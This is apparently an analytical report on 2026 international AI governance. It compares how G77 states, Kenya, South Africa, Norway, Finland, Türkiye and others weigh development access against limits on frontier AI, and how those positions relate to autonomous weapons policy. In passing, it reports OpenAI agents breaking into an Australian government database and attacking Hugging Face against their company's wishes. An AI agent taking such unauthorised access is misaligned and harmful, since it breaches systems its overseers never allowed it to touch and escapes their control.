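The G77 gave its fullest recent account of what it wants at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. Uruguay's delegation delivered G77 and China's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) and called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group listed four priorities:

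1. capacity-building as a permanent part of international cooperation, including technology transfer and fair access to data
2. voluntary funding to pay for it
3. a Dialogue that produces practical projects as well as discussion
4. better coordination between UN bodies

None of the four is a limit on AI. The speech mentions capacity-building and financing five times each, but never mentions testing, capability thresholds, bans or frontier models. The G77 did call transparency, accountability and human oversight "essential", but said countries would need concrete support to put such principles into practice. It also asked for respect for each country's "policy space", meaning its freedom to choose its own rules, which a government could invoke to oppose an international inspectorate.

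A joint statement, like the consensus texts on weapons, does not reliably show what any one member would accept. The G77 made this one with China, whose companies build some of the most powerful models, so Sierra Leone or Costa Rica might accept much stricter rules than the group can propose.

African governments have jointly taken a firmer position on weapons than on civilian AI. As early as 2021, the African Group asked the experts in Geneva for a binding treaty with prohibitions, as ECOWAS recalled in Freetown. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, is mostly about development. Its five areas are using AI's benefits, building capabilities, reducing risks, attracting investment and cooperating. It covers risks such as bias, job losses and threats to privacy, but does not propose a threshold at which developers should stop.

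India hosted an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, following those at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration. The declaration calls for spreading access to AI and its benefits, and on safety it relies mainly on voluntary measures and shared technical resources, which is step 1. With so many endorsers, the declaration is no better a guide to a champion's views than the UN's consensus resolutions.

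Individual governments took a similar line at the Global Dialogue. The Government of Lesotho's *Country Statement of the Kingdom of Lesotho* (2026) supported the statements of the G77 and the African Group. Uganda asked for equal partnership so that every country would have a voice in decisions about AI, according to its Ministry of ICT (2026). Delegations from 163 countries attended. The co-chairs' summary records calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026).

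In more than 1,500 written submissions to the Dialogue, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups, including companies, academics and civil society, put safety first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* (2026). All groups ranked transparency, accountability and human oversight highly. This is fairly good evidence that governments see access as the more urgent problem. But this rough ranking doesn't show that they would oppose a safety rule, because a lower priority may still matter a great deal to them.

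Calls for bans in Geneva came mostly from people who were not representing governments. IISD (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of his four priorities, with safety, capacity and transparency. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that participants at a separate meeting of campaigners, companies and officials asked for agreed red lines, a duty on developers to keep their systems controllable, and safety expertise and resources outside the West.

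### The case for putting development first

People who put development first mainly fear being left out. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She objected equally to their being given standards they had little part in writing. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned that badly governed AI could leave developing countries "dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere". Both remarks come from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*.

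AI could bring developing countries large benefits, though estimates differ widely. The World Bank said in August 2026 that it could give them a century's worth of development in a decade, provided they quickly improved their power supply, internet connections and skills. The International Monetary Fund expected much less, estimating that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years in the right conditions, or roughly 0.4 per cent a year. Even the smaller gain would pay for many clinics and schools, but a country without reliable electricity or trained staff would miss most of it.

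On this view, exclusion is already doing harm, while loss of control is a forecast. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries risk "entrenching dependence on external AI solutions". Some of those systems learn from the countries' own national data, so a government could pay for a service that its citizens' data helped to train. Civil society groups used harsher language in a joint statement published before the Dialogue by CIPESA (2026), an African digital rights organisation, writing that AI had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development".

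Limits on frontier AI could make this dependence permanent. Suppose states agreed to require a licence to train any model above a certain level of capability. American and Chinese companies would already have models near that level, and the lawyers and engineers to apply for licences. A public laboratory in Nairobi that reached the same level ten years later would face an inspectorate that its competitors had helped to design. Developing countries have seen something similar with nuclear technology, where the states that already had nuclear weapons kept them.

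In Geneva, the G77 said it expects the next divide to be about "the capacity to shape technology" more than access to it. Cheap subscriptions to foreign models would therefore not satisfy its members, who want to develop, adapt and govern AI themselves. In April, at a preparatory meeting for the Dialogue, the G77 and China asked for travel support so that poorer countries could send someone.

The development-first case is a stronger objection to who writes the rules than to the rules themselves. Few of its supporters argue that OpenAI should be free to skip safety tests. Most of the gains that the World Bank and the IMF describe would come from using AI on farms and in hospitals and offices, which seldom requires the newest model. The harm from a dangerous model would also cross borders, and a government with few cybersecurity specialists might suffer more from it than California would.

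### The Philippines, Sri Lanka and Pakistan

Three Asian states that support the weapons treaty have different reasons to care about frontier AI, and only the Philippines has clearly endorsed a warning about loss of control.

The Philippines held one of the regional meetings on autonomous weapons that led up to the Vienna conference (Human Rights Watch, *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty*, 2024). Before the attack on Hugging Face, the Philippines had also twice accepted the concern about loss of control, by signing the Bletchley statement, which warned of "unintended issues of control", and the Seoul statement.

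The Philippines also has an unusually large amount to lose if AI changes quickly. Its call centres and other outsourced office services employ well over a million people, many in work that language models can partly do. The government therefore has reason to want slower change, but also to want its workers trained on the best systems. ASEAN, the group of South-East Asian states that the country chaired in 2026, has so far relied on a voluntary guide to AI governance. No part of this policy seems to come from the weapons campaign.

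Sri Lanka signed neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul statement, though the hosts may not have invited it. Its draft AI strategy of 2024, written after the government defaulted on its foreign debt in 2022, was mainly about skills, data, infrastructure and better public services. The government does not appear to have taken a position on models escaping human control.

Pakistan is on none of the lists of champions, but in 2013 it became the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. It has a security motive, since India, its much larger neighbour and rival, can spend more on military AI. Defence minister Khawaja Asif told the Security Council in September 2025 that AI could lower the threshold for using force and leave less time for diplomacy. He was warning about how quickly armies might act rather than about models that nobody can stop.

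Pakistan's support for human control also does not extend to its own nuclear forces. It was one of the nuclear-armed states that abstained on Mexico's 2025 resolution. Its national AI policy, which the cabinet approved in July 2025, aims to train a million people in AI skills by 2030. Pakistan wants a treaty on weapons that India might use against it, discretion over weapons it already has, and more civilian AI. These positions all serve its interests and together do not suggest a general commitment to restraint.

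### Why Kenya and South Africa signed

Five of the 20 countries that launched the September call belong to the G77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. That is fewer than 4 per cent of the group's members, compared with about a quarter of all other UN members. None of the 11 champions in the G77 signed at the launch, but with only five signatories from the group, that would happen about two times in three even if being a champion made no difference.

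Kenya and South Africa are the most informative of the five, because Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are rich enough to buy most of the AI they want. Neither country champions the treaty, although South Africa supports it. Their presidents do not appear to have said directly why they signed, so their reasons have to be inferred from what they were saying at the time.

On the day of the launch, Kenya's president, William Ruto, co-chaired a New York meeting of "middle powers" on AI with Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, one of the call's two organisers. Ruto spent much of his speech on dependency. He said that Africa could not supply the minerals, energy, data and talent for AI and then "import the resulting intelligence at a premium", according to KBC's *Ruto calls for stronger global cooperation on AI*. He wanted countries to pool what they have, because hardly any can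 make every chip and train every model alone.

Ruto also said that AI governance must be "globally shaped, not globally imposed". Kenya may therefore have signed partly to help write the rules before others finished them, which would have been hard from outside the group asking UN members to explore a new institution. Ruto's working relationship with Stubb probably helped too. Signing was also a small step for Kenya, which had already signed the Bletchley and Seoul statements and was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024.

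Later that week Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that it sets up cooperation on responsible AI, research and practical applications. Days earlier, the company had named Kenya in a report on threats. Within one week, Ruto's government asked for independent tests of frontier models and made an agreement with a company that builds them. It evidently did not think it would lose access by asking for limits.

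South Africa's position was more ambitious than the call. On 13 September, eight days before the launch, President Cyril Ramaphosa told the BRICS summit in New Delhi that developers themselves were warning of systems that "may become difficult for human beings to control". According to SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), he agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies should face outside checks, audits and government oversight. He compared AI companies to airlines, drug makers and nuclear power stations, which already face such oversight.

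Ramaphosa asked BRICS to create an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. Governments would back it with mandatory incident reports, principles of meaningful human control, and safeguards that strengthen as systems become more capable. At the same time, they would invest in AI capacity that developing countries control. *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI* notes that this last condition distinguishes his proposal from most campaigns for frontier safety. The proposal is close to step 3 (an international body with standards, verification and capability thresholds) because its safeguards rise with capability.

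Ramaphosa applied the weapons campaign's central phrase, "meaningful human control", to AI in general. Given South Africa's record on earlier weapons bans, this looks like carry-over from the weapons debate to AI, and it is some of the clearest verbal evidence of that from any government. However, the phrase is now also used outside disarmament, and a speechwriter could have picked it up from general discussion of AI.

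South Africa also cited recent events to explain its position. Its UN ambassador, Mxolisi Sizo Nkosi, said that technology companies had themselves called for slower development because of "uncontrolled models" and "rogue behaviour by AI systems" (Molobela, 2026, *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*). South Africa had not signed at Bletchley or in Seoul. If its commitment on weapons were enough to produce support for frontier limits, one might have expected that support sooner, though South Africa may not have been invited.

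In the same speech, Ramaphosa also supported China's proposal for an AI ecosystem for BRICS countries, according to The Citizen's *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks* (2026). He wanted the technology to spread among developing countries while someone independent checked it, a position that would be hard to classify as either safety first or development first.

### Whether access and limits compete

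Several of these texts combine help for poorer countries with restrictions on AI, but in very different proportions.

| Text or proposal | Help with access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Freetown communiqué, April 2024 | A general wish in the preamble | Bans and rules for autonomous weapons only |
| African Union strategy, July 2024 | Skills, data, infrastructure and investment | General measures to reduce risks |
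| India summit declaration, February 2026 | Wider access to AI and its benefits | Mainly voluntary measures |
| G77 and China, July 2026 | Technology transfer, data, skills and funding | Human oversight and other broad principles |
| South Africa's BRICS proposal, September 2026 | Investment in developing countries' own AI capacity | Independent evaluation, incident reports, and safeguards that rise with capability |
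| September 2026 call | Scientific expertise and trusted evaluation | Testing, incident reports and a possible international body |

Limits on frontier AI do not have to reduce poorer countries' access to it. If American law required OpenAI to let outsiders test a model before release, a clinic in Freetown might wait a few months longer for the model but would lose nothing else. It might benefit from the test results, since its staff could not test the model themselves. The "trusted evaluation" that the call requests in every region would help poorer countries decide which systems to buy.

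They conflict more when a limit controls who may possess a model. Governments and universities in poor countries can download some models free, adapt them to local languages and run them without a foreign company's permission. If states forbade developers to release powerful models this way, the companies' customers could still use them over the internet, but a government could not run one independently. Export controls on chips cause a similar conflict. A ban on training beyond a certain capability would be harder to judge, because it would stop the leaders from pulling further ahead but might also stop everyone else from catching up.

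Time and money are also scarce. A small foreign ministry may have one diplomat for all of digital policy, and working on verification leaves her less time for funding. The same donors might have to pay for both an inspectorate and data centres.

Kenya and South Africa provide a limited test of these arguments. Both governments often talk about dependency, and they signed the call even though it promised them no computing power or access to models. But both are among Africa's larger economies and have more AI researchers than most of their neighbours, so they could hope to take part in evaluating models. Sierra Leone would have gained less from the same text. No other African country signed at the launch, which may mean that the offer was too small or that few of them had been asked.

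Some people who want limits also think that poorer countries have more power to secure them than those countries realise. At an event around the Global Dialogue, speakers said that countries on the "demand side" can use their markets, energy, labour and public purchasing to insist on safeguards. FES Geneva, the local office of a German political foundation, reported that the landmine ban was also cited there as an example of small and medium-sized states containing an extreme risk. A developing country that took this approach would use AI companies' interest in its market to win limits, rather than giving up limits in return for access to AI.

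### What a count of speeches can show

Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, up from five in 2022. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a New York University review of that week, reports that control, accountability and fair access were all prominent. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

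The rise from five to 128 is good evidence that governments now think AI deserves time in their most public speech of the year, but it doesn't show what they want done about AI. Trump is one of the 128, and he mentioned AI to dismiss its dangers. A leader who spent three paragraphs on access to AI and one on controlling it may have been responding to the previous speaker or addressing voters at home.

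What governments say also depends considerably on the forum. In Geneva in July, the official subject was cooperation on AI for everyone, and governments asked for capacity. In New York in September, after the attack on Hugging Face, more of them talked about control. The timing suggests that some priorities had changed, but the meetings also had different agendas and speakers.

Ramaphosa's emphasis on AI has varied between speeches. At a Google conference in Johannesburg in July 2026, he urged Africans to adopt AI services on a large scale and warned that hesitation would leave them behind. Two months later in New Delhi, he warned about systems beyond human control. The positions are compatible, but counting words in either speech alone would have given a misleading idea of his policy.

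South Africa had no national AI policy when Ramaphosa made his proposal to BRICS. The government had withdrawn its draft in April after finding that the reference list contained invented academic sources, apparently generated by an AI system. A new draft was due to reach the cabinet in November. If it requires developers to report serious incidents and submit to independent evaluation, as he asked other countries to do, that will be better evidence of his priorities than his statements in Johannesburg or New Delhi.

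## States that back frontier AI limits without leading on autonomous weapons

Seventeen of the 20 countries that launched the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI had not sponsored the 2025 draft resolution on autonomous weapons. Some, such as Norway, still support a binding treaty on the weapons, while others, such as Türkiye, have resisted one. The states that resisted are the more useful cases because support for a treaty cannot explain why they signed the call.

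### Norway and Finland

The call's two organisers were on opposite sides of the ban on cluster munitions. Jonas Gahr Støre, now Norway's prime minister, was foreign minister when Norway started the talks that produced the 2008 ban. Alexander Stubb, now Finland's president, was foreign minister when Finland decided that year not to sign, because it wanted to keep the weapons for its defence.

Støre therefore has experience gathering willing governments without waiting for the largest powers, and he seems to be using the same method for frontier AI. This is some evidence that a politician can apply the methods of humanitarian disarmament to AI policy. But Støre learned those methods well before the campaign against autonomous weapons began, and he explained the call by saying that AI could be a considerable security risk. He said companies should develop the most advanced models only as fast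 as people could keep control of them (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). Stubb said the world could compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he preferred cooperation.

The Norwegian government also worries about depending on foreign technology. Its *Tale på NORA årskonferanse for 2026* (2026), a speech to AI researchers, says that the state is paying for Norwegian language models partly for "national sovereignty and control over our own data", and that it has given 1.3 billion kroner to national AI research centres. None of this would produce a frontier model, so Norway has to find other ways to influence the companies that build them.

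Finland wants rules for autonomous weapons, but it is absent from the sponsor lists and other countries have led the campaign. In 2019 a previous government's programme included the aim of banning weapons systems based on AI. In 2022 Finland joined France, Germany, Norway and others in proposing that states outlaw autonomous weapons beyond human control and regulate the rest. It also supported the 2025 call for negotiations in Geneva.

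Finland has moved in the opposite direction on landmines. Its parliament voted by 157 to 18 in June 2025 to leave the landmine treaty, Finland notified the UN on 10 July, and the withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026. Estonia and Latvia, which also signed the AI call, had left two weeks earlier. Four more signatories (Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) never joined the landmine treaty. At least seven of the 20 countries (35 per cent) were therefore outside the treaty when they signed the AI call, compared with about a fifth of all UN members. A shared belief in humanitarian disarmament is unlikely to have brought this group together.

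### Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates were among the eight countries that abstained in committee on the first autonomous weapons resolution in 2023. According to the United Nations, the others were China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and Syria, and the five that voted against were Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. Two of these 13 states (15 per cent) signed the AI call at its launch, compared with 10 per cent of all UN members. The group is too small to show a trend, but some governments that resisted the resolution still asked for control of frontier models.

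Türkiye has military and commercial reasons to avoid a weapons treaty, since it is a major exporter of armed drones. In 2021 UN experts on Libya reported that forces there had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which the experts said could attack without a data link to its operator. A treaty could restrict Turkish manufacturers. Türkiye has no company at the frontier of general-purpose AI, so rules for frontier models would mostly restrict American and Chinese companies. It can therefore consistently oppose the treaty and support the rules.

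The Emirates have more to lose from limits on frontier AI. A state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi builds the Falcon language models, and the country is a partner in a very large data centre project with OpenAI. But the project needs advanced American chips, which the Emirates can import only with Washington's permission. A reputation for handling AI safely might help them keep that permission, but that seems an unlikely reason to sign a call that Washington dislikes. They may simply have wanted an early role in designing any new institution.

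### Canada, Australia and Singapore

Canada and Australia prefer to apply existing law to autonomous weapons. In 2023 they joined the United States, the United Kingdom and several other countries in submitting draft articles to the expert group in Geneva. The prohibitions in that draft mostly restated what the laws of war already require. Canada's government had promised in 2019 to promote a ban, so its position seems to have weakened. Australia has argued for years that a new treaty would be premature.

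*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, has raised a separate idea with other leaders, a "technology stability" board that would regulate AI. Carney used to chair the Financial Stability Board, through which the large economies coordinate their rules for banks. If that was his model, the proposal owes more to financial regulation than to disarmament. When asked about the international effort, his AI minister, Evan Solomon, seemed reluctant to claim a leading role for Canada. He pointed instead to domestic laws and to 150 million dollars for work on safer AI by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel.

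In December 2025, Australia's government published a national AI plan that dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory "guardrails" on high-risk AI and relied mainly on existing laws. Nine months later, its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed a call for mandatory testing. Two days after the launch, he disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and opened files that were not public, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The incident may have prompted him to sign, but it isn't clear whether he knew about it when he agreed to do so.

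Singapore does not appear to have taken a clear side on a weapons treaty. It co-hosted the 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI, which ended with a voluntary "blueprint for action". It has been more active on frontier AI, and in 2025 it brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research. Singapore depends on trade with both the United States and China and benefits from being a place where they can meet. These reasons are enough to explain its interest in common standards, whatever its views on disarmament.

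| State | Position on autonomous weapons | Likely reasons for backing frontier limits |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Supports a binding treaty | Security, dependence on foreign firms, and Støre's experience with cluster munitions |
| Finland | Supports negotiations, but has left the landmine treaty | Security and cooperation between governments |
| Türkiye | Abstained in 2023 and opposes steps towards a binding instrument | Security and a say in how states evaluate AI |
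| United Arab Emirates | Abstained in 2023 | Possibly a role in any new institution |
| Canada | Promised to promote a ban in 2019, undeclared by 2024 | Safety, with financial regulation as a possible model |
| Australia | Prefers to rely on existing law | Security, perhaps including the attack on its own website |
| Singapore | Backs voluntary rules for military AI, unclear on a treaty | Common standards and its position between the major powers |

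### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

Two days after the launch, the Security Council discussed the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. France had been interested in the subject before the summer's attacks. On 31 December 2025, France, Denmark and Greece supported a joint statement on AI and international peace that Slovenia initiated, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

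The Council first heard from Bengio and three company heads, all of whom wanted more international cooperation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most specific proposals. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that he wanted states to agree to build systems to assess models and verify commitments, adopt common tests for loss of control, and prohibit the use of AI to develop biological weapons. On the scale of limits, these proposals run from step 2 (testing and incident reporting) to step 4 (bans on named uses). An American company therefore asked for more at this meeting than most of the weapons treaty's champions have asked for anywhere.

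Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do, but warned governments against making decisions out of fear. He thought the greatest danger was that a few companies and countries would have powerful AI while everyone else lacked it.

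Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, based most of his speech on these warnings. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he asked for rigorous testing of frontier models, enough access for governments to see what companies are doing, and stronger defences against incidents that testing fails to prevent. He also wanted a single set of global principles and standards, and said Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. He did not propose a new international body.

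France went further when Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot said that companies should not develop capabilities faster than people learn to understand and control them. He asked states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He compared the moment to the early nuclear age, when governments also had to regulate a technology "in order to make the most of its potential and avoid the worst" (Financial Express, *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*).

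China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency responses and cooperation across borders, Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. He gave development and security equal importance and said that countries should be free to choose whose AI they use. China is not opposed to international oversight if the UN provides the framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but it attaches conditions that would make strict limits difficult. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) says that global governance must protect every country's right to develop AI. That right and free choice of supplier would benefit Chinese companies, because many developing countries are potential customers.

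Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global control of AI. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he told the UN Security Council, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He wanted each country to make its own laws and said that American agencies already worked with developers on testing. He had taken the same position before the summer's attacks, saying in New Delhi in February that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Russia also wanted decisions about control to remain national, although it accepted dialogue between governments by consensus.

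The American rejection was partial. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington the next day, the United States and China had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. The Center on International Cooperation later described the result as a narrow deal on incidents. Washington can evidently accept one measure from step 2 when it deals directly with Beijing, without an international body.

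| State | Frontier AI, September 2026 | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| France | Common UN rules and a global mechanism | Joined the 2025 call to begin negotiations |
| United Kingdom | Testing, access for governments and global standards | Prefers existing law, and did not join the 2025 call |
| China | Cooperation through the UN, with a right to develop AI | Abstained in 2023, and would ban only a narrow class of weapons |
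| United States | National rules, with limited exchange about incidents | Voted against the 2025 and 2026 resolutions |

China says it favours a ban on some autonomous weapons, but its 2022 proposal described them so narrowly that the ban might cover almost no weapon an army would want. One of the features it listed was that nobody could stop the weapon after launch.

Britain is the best counterexample of the four. It organised the Bletchley summit in 2023 and founded the first government institute for AI safety, yet it has tried to keep the weapons talks in a forum where any state can block a treaty. The United States is the most consistent, but its consistency is little evidence that a state's position on one kind of limit affects its position on the other. A government that dislikes international rules for American technology will oppose both, whether or not it sees a connection between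 them.

### Security or humanitarian concern

Campaigners against landmines asked armies to give up a weapon that many of them owned and found useful, because it harmed civilians. The governments that want controls on frontier AI mostly ask foreign companies to reduce a danger to those governments' own countries, which is closer to a security argument than a humanitarian one.

Their own explanations fit this reading. Miliband told the Council that governments cannot leave "the first duty of government to protect our people" to private companies. France argued that the subject belongs to the Security Council because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. A European diplomat told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the key question was whether algorithms reacting to each other could one day start a war. Støre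 had also spoken in terms of security in Norway, so the Security Council setting alone may not explain this emphasis.

Støre's comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also comes from security policy. IAEA inspections let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas humanitarian campaigners wanted to ban nuclear weapons for everyone. The comparison also has a practical weakness. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, and both superpowers were members when it began in 1957, but an AI agency founded against American wishes would have no right to inspect most of the leading AI companies.

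Security concerns explain Finland's position much better than humanitarian ones. A government that fears Russia may want landmines on its border and also want outside experts to test an AI model that could break into its hospitals or power stations. If Finland's main concern were humanitarian, leaving the landmine treaty would be hard to reconcile with the rest of its policy. The two kinds of argument do overlap, though. West African governments supported the autonomous weapons treaty partly because they feared that armed groups would acquire the weapons, and the AI call asks for respect for international law. António Guterres, who wants limits on both autonomous weapons and frontier AI, said in the same week that machines must never make life-and-death decisions.

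Dependence on foreign models adds to the security concern. The Indian Express reported that Hugging Face told the Council it had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. In an emergency, a country without its own models might be limited to the defences a foreign company allows. This gives governments a reason, unrelated to autonomous weapons, to ask for access to models as well as limits on them.

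### What follows for carry-over

Türkiye's signature shows that a government can back limits on frontier AI without leading on autonomous weapons, or even supporting a treaty on them. Norway and Finland are weaker evidence because both want negotiations and may have absorbed some of the campaign's ideas about human control without sponsoring its resolutions. None of these cases shows that leading on weapons has no effect on support for frontier AI limits.

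Because sponsors of the weapons draft are only 21 of the UN's 193 members, we should expect most signatories of the AI call to be non-sponsors, even if support carries over fairly strongly from one issue to the other. If sponsoring the draft made a state twice as likely to sign the call, about 16 of the 20 signatories would still be non-sponsors, close to the actual number of 17.

Governments can also adopt the same policy for different reasons. Canada may have borrowed from banking and Australia may have reacted to an attack, while Austria's experience with weapons shaped at least how it presented its AI centre. But the counter-cases weaken the claim that concern about frontier AI comes mainly from concern about human control of weapons. If it did, the organisers would probably have been champions of the treaty, and neither was.

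### Whether existing law would be quicker

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch said in the cash.ch report that these governments worry about losing control of a technology when they are really losing control of the companies that make it. A week before the call, he argued in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* (Spielkamp, 2026) that the real loss of control would come if politicians and journalists repeated the companies' warnings. He would rather see existing laws enforced, including those against hacking, than wait years for a global agreement.

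Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, faced a similar objection when an interviewer for the public broadcaster NRK asked what an appeal would change. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reported that he conceded the question was fair. But he saw no alternative to diplomacy because a few companies in a few countries control the most advanced research, and Norway cannot end its dependence on them through prosecution.

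Existing law also has gaps that a new agreement could fill. Twelve of the 20 countries that launched the call are outside the EU and have no part in enforcing its AI Act. The attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test, and EU rules may not cover a model that a company has so far used only on its own computers in the United States. Laws against hacking generally require intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove if a company's AI agents had acted against its wishes.

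Awkwardly, Spielkamp shares his preference for existing law with the Trump administration. Trump said the Department of Justice would watch AI closely, and Kratsios listed existing law enforcement among the reasons no global regulator was necessary. Spielkamp would use the same laws for nearly the opposite purpose, to punish the companies and their executives. Without American cooperation, his proposal depends mostly on the European Commission.

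Enforcement and negotiation need not delay each other, since Commission officials handle enforcement and foreign ministries handle negotiation. The danger is that governments sign a call instead of acting, as might happen in Australia if the government asks the world for mandatory tests but never requires them at home. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission, which can already fine developers. If the Commission finds serious breaches but doesn't act while diplomats discuss a new agency, Spielkamp will have been right about the harm done by waiting.
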